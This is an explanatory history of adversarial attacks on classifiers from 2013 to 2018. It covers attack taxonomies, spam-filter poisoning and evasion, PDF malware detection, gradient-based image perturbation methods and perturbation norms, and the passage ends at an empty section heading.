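# How adversarial examples in deep networks reshaped attack classification, 2013–2018

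## How attacks on classifiers were sorted before 2013

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The term became widely known through experiments on deep networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition. In 2013 and 2014, researchers found that they could make such a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, is older. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004. By 2006 the field had a scheme for sorting attacks, which the image experiments later showed to be incomplete.

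### Scores, labels and training

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "spam" for an e-mail or "cat" for a photograph. Most classifiers compute one or more scores and use a simple rule to turn them into a label. SpamBayes, a free spam filter, gives each message a single score between 0 and 1. With the default settings, it labels a message "ham" (legitimate mail) if the score is up to 0.15, "spam" if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between. An attacker who wants a different label has to move the score across one of those thresholds.

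Developers collect a training set of inputs with their correct labels, and an algorithm learns the scoring rule by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit this data. The loss measures how bad the fit is. It is usually zero when the prediction matches the label, and it grows as the prediction gets worse. A common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the model's output for the input x and y is the correct answer. If y is 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 and an output of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.64. Training searches for parameters that make the total loss small.

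A gradient lists how fast the loss (or a score) rises as each number that can be changed rises a little. The training algorithm computes the gradient for a neural network's parameters and moves them in the opposite direction to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the input, which shows which pixels to change and in which direction. The first attacks of this kind on trained models date from about 2013.

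Training time is when the model's parameters can still change. Test time is when the trained model labels new inputs, which, despite the name, includes everyday use. The two can alternate. If an organisation retrains its spam filter every week on the mail that has arrived, a message the filter labels on Monday can become a training example on Friday. Most learning methods assume that training data and later data come from the same source and follow the same pattern. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) treat the attacker's power to break this assumption as the subject's central difficulty.

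They also explain that sorting attacks is the first step in evaluating a system's security. The evaluator identifies the classes of attack the system faces, tests it against each, and then strengthens it. Calling a filter "secure" means little without naming the attacks it withstands. The classes are based on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

### Influence, violation and specificity

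In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) developed the scheme that most later work builds on. They designed it for intrusion detectors, programs that monitor network traffic for break-ins. The scheme sorts attacks by the answers to three questions.

**Influence** describes whether the attacker affects what the model learns. A causative attack does this through control over training data. An exploratory attack targets the finished model without changing its training, for example by sending it crafted inputs and watching its decisions. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) defines exploratory attacks as those that affect only test data, and causative attacks as those that affect training data and sometimes test data too. Most researchers now say "poisoning" and "evasion" instead, but "evasion" covers fewer attacks than "exploratory".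 For example, querying a filter to find out whose mail it was trained on is an exploratory attack but doesn't involve evasion.

The **security violation** category sorts attacks by the harm their errors do, assuming a classifier that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives. An availability attack stops the system from serving its legitimate users. In 2006 this meant causing so many false negatives and false positives (harmless inputs that the filter blocks) that the system became unusable. By 2010 it meant denial of service, usually through false positives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model. For example, a spam filter's treatment of certain keywords can reveal what its users write about and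 to whom.

**Specificity** is how narrowly the attacker chooses which inputs are misclassified. Barreno and colleagues describe it as a spectrum from targeted attacks, which focus on one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed if any input from a broad class is misclassified. Later papers on deep networks used "targeted" differently, to mean an attack that aims for one chosen wrong label.

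Two answers to each question make eight classes, or twelve if privacy is added as a third answer to one of them. Some classes had few known examples. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues knew of few exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system. Their main example was a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender, so that bounced messages flood the victim's inbox, which doesn't require an error by any classifier. They also imagined someone slowing a filter down with e-mails full of images that take long to process. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still set the class aside as of no current interest. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, lists attacks that increase a model's response time as an ordinary kind of availability attack. This is a good argument for sorting attacks by questions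 rather than just listing known ones, because the questions can define a class before attacks of that kind are known.

*FRAME* also shows that the old vocabulary remains in use. It keeps the terms "causative" and "exploratory", and "integrity", "availability" and "privacy", but extends "causative" to cover an attacker who alters the model's parameters directly.

### Two attacks on spam filters

In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) described it as one of the most common techniques. It works because a statistical filter scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines these into a spam score for the message. Adding enough words typical of legitimate mail lowers that score without changing the sales pitch.

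According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words did not get spam past a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as separate evidence. Random words even made the filter more accurate. Adding words more frequent in legitimate mail than in spam did work, and using feedback from the filter to pick the words worked very well. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that, in this line of work, adding relatively few words got around 50% of blocked spam through.

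On Barreno's questions, this is an exploratory attack because the filter stays unchanged, and an integrity attack because spam gets in. Its specificity depends on whether the spammer needs one particular advertisement to arrive, which makes the attack targeted, or would accept any of several, which makes it indiscriminate. Barreno and colleagues rightly list Lowd and Meek's work under both, because the doctored message alone does not show which kind of attack it is. The title of the Virus Bulletin article can mislead, because "Bayesian poisoning" there refers to adding words to spam, which is evasion in today's terms as long as the filter does not retrain on that spam.

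*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* defines poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted points into the training data. It stresses that an attacker can rarely reach an existing training database but can often supply new data for it. For example, anyone can send mail to a spam filter.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how to attack SpamBayes through its training data. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends e-mails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly marks them as spam and retrains the filter. The filter then treats all those words as evidence of spam and starts to block legitimate mail that contains them.

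The arithmetic shows why a few messages are enough. Before some smoothing, SpamBayes gives a word w the score

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)),

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain w. Take a training set with 5,000 messages of each kind and a word that occurs in ten legitimate messages and one spam message. Its score is 1/11, or about 0.09. Add 101 attack messages containing the word, and the score jumps to about 0.91. A common word barely moves: one that occurs in 2,000 legitimate and 500 spam messages goes from 0.20 to 0.23. As Huang and colleagues point out, the attacker faces a trade-off here, because the rare words that are easiest to shift are also the least likely to turn up in the victim's future mail.

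Barreno and colleagues give results for training sets of about 1,000 messages, 1% of which were attack messages. SpamBayes labelled 97% of legitimate mail as ham without an attack, 66% after an attack with a spelling checker's word list, and 47% after an attack with a list of common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The 1% figure understates how much the attacker put in because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the attack messages are very long. In a larger experiment with 10,000 training messages, an attack amounting to 2% of the messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

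The same researchers also tried a focused attack, which aims to block one expected message. A contractor, for example, might send a customer spam containing the names of a rival company, its products and its staff so that the customer's filter blocks the rival's bid. When the attacker guessed half the words of the target message and again controlled 1% of the training set, the filter labeled only 5.8% of target messages "ham" and most of the rest "unsure".

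| Question | Good-word attack | Dictionary attack | Focused attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Exploratory | Causative | Causative |
| Security violation | Integrity | Availability | Availability |
| Specificity | Depends on the spammer's aim | Indiscriminate | Targeted |

The dictionary and focused attacks differ only in the last row, but a defence that works against one can largely fail against the other. Barreno and colleagues tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and throws out any message that causes markedly more errors on a sample of known mail. It removed every dictionary message, but only 7% of focused messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. This is probably because a focused attack targets one future e-mail, and the sample may contain nothing like it. The dictionary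 result therefore does not establish protection against "causative availability attacks" in general.

### A change of any size

None of Barreno's questions concerns how much the attacker changes the input, so a good-word attack that adds five words falls in the same class as one that adds five thousand. The 2006 paper does assume that the inputs form a metric space, meaning that any two have a defined distance between them, but no class depends on that distance.

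For spam this was reasonable, because the spammer needs a message that sells something, and it need not resemble an earlier draft. Barreno and colleagues observe that heavy disguise may make the message less persuasive, but they treat this practical limit as a side consideration. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, a second paper from 2005, did include a measure of change. It starts from a base instance, the input that the attacker would ideally send, and assigns a cost aᵢ to each unit of change in feature i. The attacker then looks for the lowest-cost input that gets past the classifier. The total cost, the sum of aᵢ·|xᵢ − xᵢᵇᵃˢᵉ| over all features, is a weighted distance. It described the attacker's problem, but nobody had yet used it as a category for sorting attacks.

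A classifier small enough to work out by hand makes the gap visible. Its input is an image of four pixels, x1 to x4, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It computes three scores, and the highest one gives the label:

- A = 0
- B = 4·x1 − 3
- C = 2·(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) − 5.2

The starting image is uniform grey, with all four pixels at 0.5. This gives scores of B = −1 and C = −1.2, so the label is A. The gradient of B is 4 for x1 and 0 for the other pixels, while the gradient of C is 2 for every pixel. Raising x1 by 0.1 therefore adds 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C.

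Suppose one attacker raises x1 to 0.8 and leaves the other pixels unchanged. Then B = 0.2 and C = −0.6, so the label is B. Another attacker sets all four pixels to 1, which gives B = 1 and C = 2.8, so the label is C. Both attacks are exploratory, and both are targeted in Barreno's sense if the attacker cares only about this one image. Whether they violate integrity or availability can't be determined until someone decides which label stands for something harmful. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues confined their analysis to two classes and left larger numbers to future work. The scheme therefore does not distinguish the two attacks, even though one brightened a single pixel and the other replaced a grey picture with a white one, for which C may well be the correct label.

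Later schemes kept the three questions and added to them. Biggio and Roli, for example, also ask which error the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what limits apply to changing the data. By 2018, a person classifying an attack on a trained model had learned to ask:

1. How far may the attacker change the input, and by what measure of distance?
2. Does any wrong label count as success, or only one that the attacker has chosen?
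3. What does the attacker know about the model and its training data?
4. Which answers can the attacker collect from the model: scores, labels only, or none?
5. Does the attacker know about the defence and design the attack against it?
6. Which algorithm produced the attack, and with what settings?
7. What do these terms mean when the input is text or speech, or when the model chooses actions?
8. Could a real attacker make the allowed change, and would a real attacker need to stay within it?

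## The image experiments of 2013 and 2014

In 2013 two groups of researchers independently used gradients to find inputs that a trained model mislabels. One group studied spam and malware, where someone profits from getting past a classifier. They limited how far an input could change and searched within that limit for the lowest classifier score. The other group wanted to know what deep networks learn and had no attacker in mind. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the input that produced it.

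### A PDF detector that seemed safe

PDF files can carry malicious code, and some detectors look for signs of it in a file's structure. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013), Šrndić and Laskov trained such a detector with several learning methods and tried to evade each version. They assumed that the attacker knows the model and can add content to a malicious file but can't remove any.

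The linear classifier was easy to evade. Its score is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, so each added instance of a given feature changes the score by the same amount. The attacker finds the feature that counts most strongly as harmless and keeps adding it until the file passes.

Another version was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares the input with stored training examples and gives nearby examples far more weight than distant ones. The model is nonlinear, so the effect of adding a feature depends on what else is in the file. Šrndić and Laskov tested it with what they considered the strongest conceivable imitation attack. They took the benign file that the model classified most confidently and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The number of missed files rose from 28 to 30. They reported a success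 rate of 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut a linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%. They had no rigorous explanation for the RBF model's robustness, but concluded that it "must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation", which they called hard to invert.

Biggio and Roli recall that this claim made them ask what an attack designed for nonlinear models could do. Such an attack doesn't have to invert anything, because the attacker can follow the gradient and recompute it after every small change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, wrote this as an optimisation problem:

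minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original malicious file, g is the classifier's score (negative for files it labels legitimate), d is a distance and d_max is its limit. The attack repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient until the score stops falling. If a step exceeds d_max, the attack moves the result back to the edge of the allowed region. Biggio and colleagues wanted the lowest possible score because a defender could catch a borderline file by shifting the threshold slightly.

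An attack that follows the gradient of a classifier's score fails where the score is flat, because a gradient near zero gives no direction. "Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" (2013) therefore added a "mimicry" term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files.

The researchers tested the attack on PDF detectors that count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. The attacker could only add keywords, so d_max was the number they could add. With each detector set to block 0.5% of legitimate files, adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear SVM. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, but it also missed more files as the attacker added keywords. The neural networks' scores were flat around most malicious files, so the networks seemed much more robust until the researchers added the mimicry term to the attack. Without mimicry,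 the attack worked almost as well when the researchers computed its gradients on a substitute model instead of the target detector.

These results refuted the inference that nonlinear models are safe, though not directly the 0.025% figure, because Šrndić and Laskov's detector used different features. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits Biggio and colleagues with the first evidence that attackers can evade nonlinear malware detectors at test time. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov then used the gradient attack in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) and reversed their earlier view.

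The 2013 evasion paper also includes an example from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The attack changes a 3 until an SVM labels it 7. The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Biggio and Roli later wrote that the paper reported the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but according to the paper itself, the SVM in this example was linear.

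### The smallest change to a photograph

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined the assumption that networks generalise from a correctly classified image to others very close to it, giving them the same label. Biggio and Roli say that the group tried to visualise what networks had learned by looking for the smallest edits that changed an image's label, and expected those edits to alter the background or the object's shape.

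For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The L2 norm ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.3 to one pixel and 0.4 to another gives a norm of 0.5. The last condition keeps every pixel in the valid range. Lowd and Meek had asked a similar question about spam in 2005, when they looked for the smallest change that gets a message past a filter.

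An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is low when the network favours label l, so the second term pulls the image towards that label while the first keeps it close to the original. The researchers minimised the sum with L-BFGS, an algorithm that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves. They repeated this for different values of c, since a small c permits large changes and a large c may leave the label unchanged. The paper describes a search for the minimum c that works, but in the formula as printed the largest working c gives the smallest change. The method is exact only for convex losses, where a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. For a deep network,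 a smaller change may exist than the one the search found.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although they looked almost identical to originals it had classified correctly. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508. For the digit experiments, the paper defines distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel. If the AlexNet figure uses the same definition, it corresponds to about 1.7 steps on the usual 0–255 pixel scale.

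This number is easy to confuse with the L2 norm, which is √n times larger for an image with n pixel values. For a digit with 784 pixels the factor is 28, so a distortion of 0.058 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.6.

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion needed to make each of six models misclassify every training image. Three of the models were linear and differed in their weight penalty, a term added during training to keep the weights small.

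| Model | Errors on unaltered test digits | Average distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

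The linear models were also vulnerable, so depth can't be the only cause. The strongest weight penalty more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the model, but the model trained with it misclassified one in five unaltered digits.

Random noise did much less damage, so the direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than the adversarial distortion for either two-layer network, caused no errors in those networks. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable to a person, accuracy was 51%.

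Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered among the ordinary images. They compared these to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a random draw almost never hits one. But many of their examples also fooled other networks, and it is hard to see why separately trained networks would have pockets in the same places.

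### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler account that begins with a linear model. If the attacker adds ηᵢ to each input xᵢ, the score changes by the sum of wᵢ·ηᵢ, where wᵢ is the input's weight. If no input may change by more than ε, the score rises most when the attacker adds ε to inputs with positive weights and subtracts ε from inputs with negative weights. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the rise is ε·m·n.

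If an attack changes each of 1,000 inputs by 0.01, and the weights have size 0.1, each input contributes 0.001 and together they move the score by 1.0. With ten inputs, the same attack moves the score by only 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel out, and the typical shift for 1,000 inputs is about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. This would explain why noise is much less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of similar size.

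Deep networks are not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are nevertheless close to linear over short distances, partly because their designers choose components that are easy to train. A common one, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the loss J is nearly linear around x, the reasoning about weights applies to its gradient, and the best perturbation within the limit ε is

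η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. Suppose the gradient for three pixels is (0.8, −0.3, 0.05) and ε is 0.1. The method changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the loss should rise by about 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.05) = 0.115. The third pixel changes as much as the first, although it matters far less, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The method needs one gradient calculation, whereas L-BFGS needs many.

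With ε = 0.25, the method caused a linear classifier to mislabel 99.9% of the altered MNIST digits. A maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of them and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong labels. Every pixel changed by a quarter of the range from black to white, about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues had needed for similar digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the larger change by arguing that an MNIST pixel represents little more than "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the result. For an ImageNet photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, another deep network.

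Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took the success of the crude fast gradient sign method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. They also gradually increased the size of the perturbation, ε, in the same direction and found that the network's scores changed in nearly straight segments, with the wrong label persisting over a wide range. This suggests that errors occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks helped little, and the combined model still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made for it. A small RBF network, which is strongly nonlinear, misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Šrndić and Laskov were therefore right that nonlinearity can help, though it did not make the models safe.

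### How the linear explanation has fared

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not account for all of the maxout network's mistakes. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe two objections by Tanay and Griffin. The first is that the ordinary score also grows with the number of inputs. If every input is 0.5 and every weight is 0.1, the score is 5 for 100 inputs and 50 for 1,000. Changing each input by 0.01 adds 0.1 and 1.0 respectively, which is 2% of the score in both cases. The argument from dimension therefore also needs a reason why the correct label's winning margin is small relative to the total score. The second objection is that some linear models are not sensitive to adversarial examples, so linearity alone can't be sufficient.

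Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the boundary between two classes is tilted and lies close to the data, so a short step in a direction where the data hardly vary can cross it. Serban and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not rule out the linear explanation, but that linearity was not the only cause.

Later attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, work better than single-step attacks. If the loss were truly linear within the allowed range, a single step would already increase it as much as possible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) interprets the advantage of many steps as a sign that local nonlinearity matters.

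Researchers still don't agree on a replacement for the linear account. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that much of the vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity alongside several other explanations, including the shape of decision boundaries and the use of features that predict labels well but are easily disturbed. The linear account still explains well why one gradient step often works. Classifying an attack does not require settling the dispute, because the fast gradient sign method is the same algorithm whichever explanation is right.

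### The distance to the nearest error

Szegedy's problem includes a measure of how much the attacker changes the image, which Barreno's scheme lacked. It can be solved exactly for the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, where every pixel starts at 0.5. The smallest change that produces label B raises x1 by just over 0.25, for an L2 norm of 0.25. The attacker who raised x1 to 0.8 made a change of 0.3, close to that minimum. The smallest change that produces label C raises all four pixels by just over 0.15, for a norm of 0.3. The attacker who turned the whole image white made a change of 1.0, more than three times the minimum for C.

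The size of the change matters more for photographs than for malware. A malicious PDF stays malicious however many harmless keywords an attacker adds, so Biggio's limit on changes only had to represent the attacker's effort. But a photograph of a bus can be altered until it no longer shows a bus. If the change is small enough, the original label is still correct and a different answer is clearly an error.

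For a real network, an attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest harmful change. Szegedy and colleagues also tried to find a lower bound by calculating the most that each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. If the network's output must move by 10 before the label changes, this guarantees that the label stays the same only for perturbations with an L2 norm below about 0.000013, far smaller than any the attack found.

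Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change that fools a model measures its sensitivity, while a security test should limit how much the attacker can change each input and count the errors as that limit grows. Suppose fooling one model takes a distortion of 0.06 on every image, while fooling another takes 0.01 on half the images and 0.11 on the rest. Both average 0.06, but an attacker limited to 0.02 could fool only the second model, on half the images. A paper that reports a perturbation size therefore has to state whether it is an average of the smallest changes found or a limit applied to every input.

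## Stating how far the input may be changed

To interpret a limit of 0.3 on an attacker's changes, the reader must know how the researchers measured them. An attacker can spread a change thinly over a whole photograph or concentrate it in a few pixels, and the measure determines which counts as smaller. Researchers usually measure a change, or perturbation, with a norm, a formula that turns it into a single number.

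### What the norms measure

Let δ be the perturbation and δᵢ the change to pixel value i. A grey image has one value per pixel and a colour image has three. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists L0, L2 and L∞ (L-infinity) as the widely used norms for adversarial examples. Some researchers also use L1.

- L0 = the number of δᵢ that are not zero
- L1 = Σ|δᵢ|, the sum of the sizes of all changes
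- L2 = √(Σδᵢ²), the ordinary straight-line distance
- L∞ = max|δᵢ|, the largest single change

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but the literature treats it as one.

A perturbation with a small L0 norm changes only a few pixels, though it may turn them from black to white. Attacks under an L1 limit also change a few pixels strongly, so Biggio and Roli liken the effect to salt-and-pepper noise. Attacks under an L2 or L∞ limit usually change all pixels slightly, which Biggio and Roli describe as a faint blurring.

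An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L1 of 78.4, an L2 of 2.8 and an L∞ of 0.1. The change to the whole image is therefore ten times smaller than the change to one pixel under L∞, but almost three times larger under L2. Carlini and Wagner note that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to choose a best one.

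### The nearest wrong label

The norm can even decide which wrong label is closest. In the four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, every pixel starts at 0.5. Label A scores 0, B scores 4·x1 − 3 (−1 at the start) and C scores 2·(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) − 5.2 (−1.2 at the start). An attacker has to change the image by slightly more than these amounts:

| Norm | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest wrong label |
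|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | B |
| L1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | B |
| L2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | B |
| L∞ | 0.25 | 0.15 | C |

Only x1 affects B, so the attacker has to raise it by 0.25 under any norm. All four pixels affect C, and L∞ measures only the largest change, so the attacker can raise all four by 0.15 and the total change still measures 0.15. C is therefore easier to attack than B under L∞, but harder under L0, which counts the pixels changed. A single pixel can rise by at most 0.5, which adds 1.0 to C, so the attacker has to change a second pixel to add the remaining 0.2.

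Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use a general rule for linear models. If the current label leads by a margin m, and w is the difference between the weights of the two competing labels, then

smallest change in Lp = m / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Lq is the dual norm of Lp. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. For label C under L∞, the weights add up to 8, so the distance is 1.2/8, or 0.15. The rule does not account for the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, and it does not cover L0.

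Designers can use the same relationship to harden a linear model. Biggio and Roli cite Xu and colleagues' result that training a linear SVM against the worst perturbation within a norm limit amounts to adding a penalty on the dual norm of its weights. Penalizing the L1 norm of the weights therefore prepares the model for L∞ attacks, and penalizing their L2 norm prepares it for L2 attacks.

### Smallest change or worst error

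Once the norm is fixed, a researcher can still ask two different questions. A minimum-distance attack, such as that of Szegedy and colleagues, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack, such as the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, looks for the worst error within a limit. For classifiers with more than two labels, Biggio and Roli write the fixed-budget problem as

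maximise [max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′)] − f_k(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max,

where x′ is the altered image, k is the correct label and f_l is the score for label l. They also allow separate limits on each pixel, which can confine the change to one object and leave the background alone.

In the four-pixel example, a minimum-distance attack under L∞ stops just past 0.15, where C's score barely exceeds A's. With a fixed budget of 0.2, the attacker raises every pixel by 0.2, and C's lead grows to 0.4.

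Biggio and Roli prefer fixed budgets for security tests because an attacker who may change the input by a given amount will seek the most confident wrong answer rather than stop at the first error. They cite Carlini and Wagner, whose high-confidence examples defeated several defences that had been tested only against minimal changes.

A security evaluation curve plots a model's accuracy against the attacker's budget, the largest change allowed to the input. It can show that a classifier that is more accurate than another on unaltered images loses that advantage once the attacker may make moderate changes.

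Biggio and Roli give the example of the iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system had to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One version of the classifier rejected any input far from its training examples. Its curve showed that this helped only against small perturbations, and the rule also caused some extra errors when there was no attack. A test with a single small perturbation limit would have made the defence look successful.

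The case for curves is strong, but it is a better argument against reporting averages than against using minimum-distance attacks. If a researcher knew the smallest change that fools the network for every image, the share of images within each budget would give the error curve. The average discards this information. Biggio and Roli also claim that a curve gives the defender an upper limit on the loss of accuracy for a given amount of noise. This holds only if the attack finds the worst perturbation at every budget, since a weaker attack would underestimate the loss.

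### From pixel counts to three norms

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, measured distortion as the percentage of pixels changed, which is L0 divided by the number of pixels. Their saliency-map attack calculates how each of the network's outputs responds to each pixel. It scores each pair of pixels by multiplying the rise in the output for the attacker's chosen wrong label by the combined fall in all other outputs. The attack sets the highest-scoring pair to full brightness and repeats the calculation until the network outputs the chosen label or the attack reaches its pixel limit.

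On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues set that limit at 14.5%. The attack changed two pixels per round, so the limit allowed 56 rounds, or 112 of the 784 pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. When the researchers asked people to read the digits, participants correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with distortion below 14.29% (112 pixels), and 71% of those above that level. The limit therefore had some support from human judgements, which was unusual among these attacks.

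The low distortion that Papernot and colleagues presented as an improvement on earlier attacks was an improvement only in the number of pixels changed. Turning 32 pixels from black to white is a change of about 5.7 in L2 and 1.0 in L∞, the largest L∞ change possible.

DeepFool is a minimum-distance attack, designed mainly for L2. It treats the network as linear around the current image, finds the nearest wrong label using the rule for linear models, and moves the image there. Because the network is not linear, the label may not change, so the attack recalculates and moves the image again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. For other norms, they replace the L2 norm of the weights with the appropriate dual norm. On the four-pixel classifier, the L2 version would move the image to B and the L∞ version would move it to C.

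Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a model's robustness as the size of the smallest L2 change that alters an image's predicted label, divided by the image's L2 norm and averaged over images. DeepFool can only estimate this, because at each step it moves the image toward the label that appears nearest and may miss a closer one. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.0019, so a change with about 1/500 of the image's norm was enough on average.

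Carlini and Wagner built one attack for each of L0, L2 and L∞. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

D is the distance, and f is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the network gives the wanted label t. They compared seven such functions, and the best needed about a third of the distortion of the worst. The version they adopted is

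f(x′) = max( [max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ] − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ),

where Z stands for the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities. With κ = 0, the attack has no incentive to go beyond the point where label t draws level. A larger κ makes it continue until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident error. The attack searches for the smallest c that works, since a large c makes it chase the wrong label with little regard for distance.

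Gradient descent can minimise this sum directly for L2 but not for the other two norms. L0 has no useful gradient because it jumps from one whole number to the next. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributed least to the error, and repeat until the attack fails with the remaining pixels. L∞ penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. To avoid this, they penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth after each success.

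All three attacks succeeded on every image they tested, with these average distances for a wrong label chosen at random:

| Images | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |

On the same MNIST network, the saliency-map attack had to change 45 or 56 pixels, depending on the version. The measured minimum number of changed pixels had thus fallen by about two thirds without any change to the model.

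### The budget as the threat model

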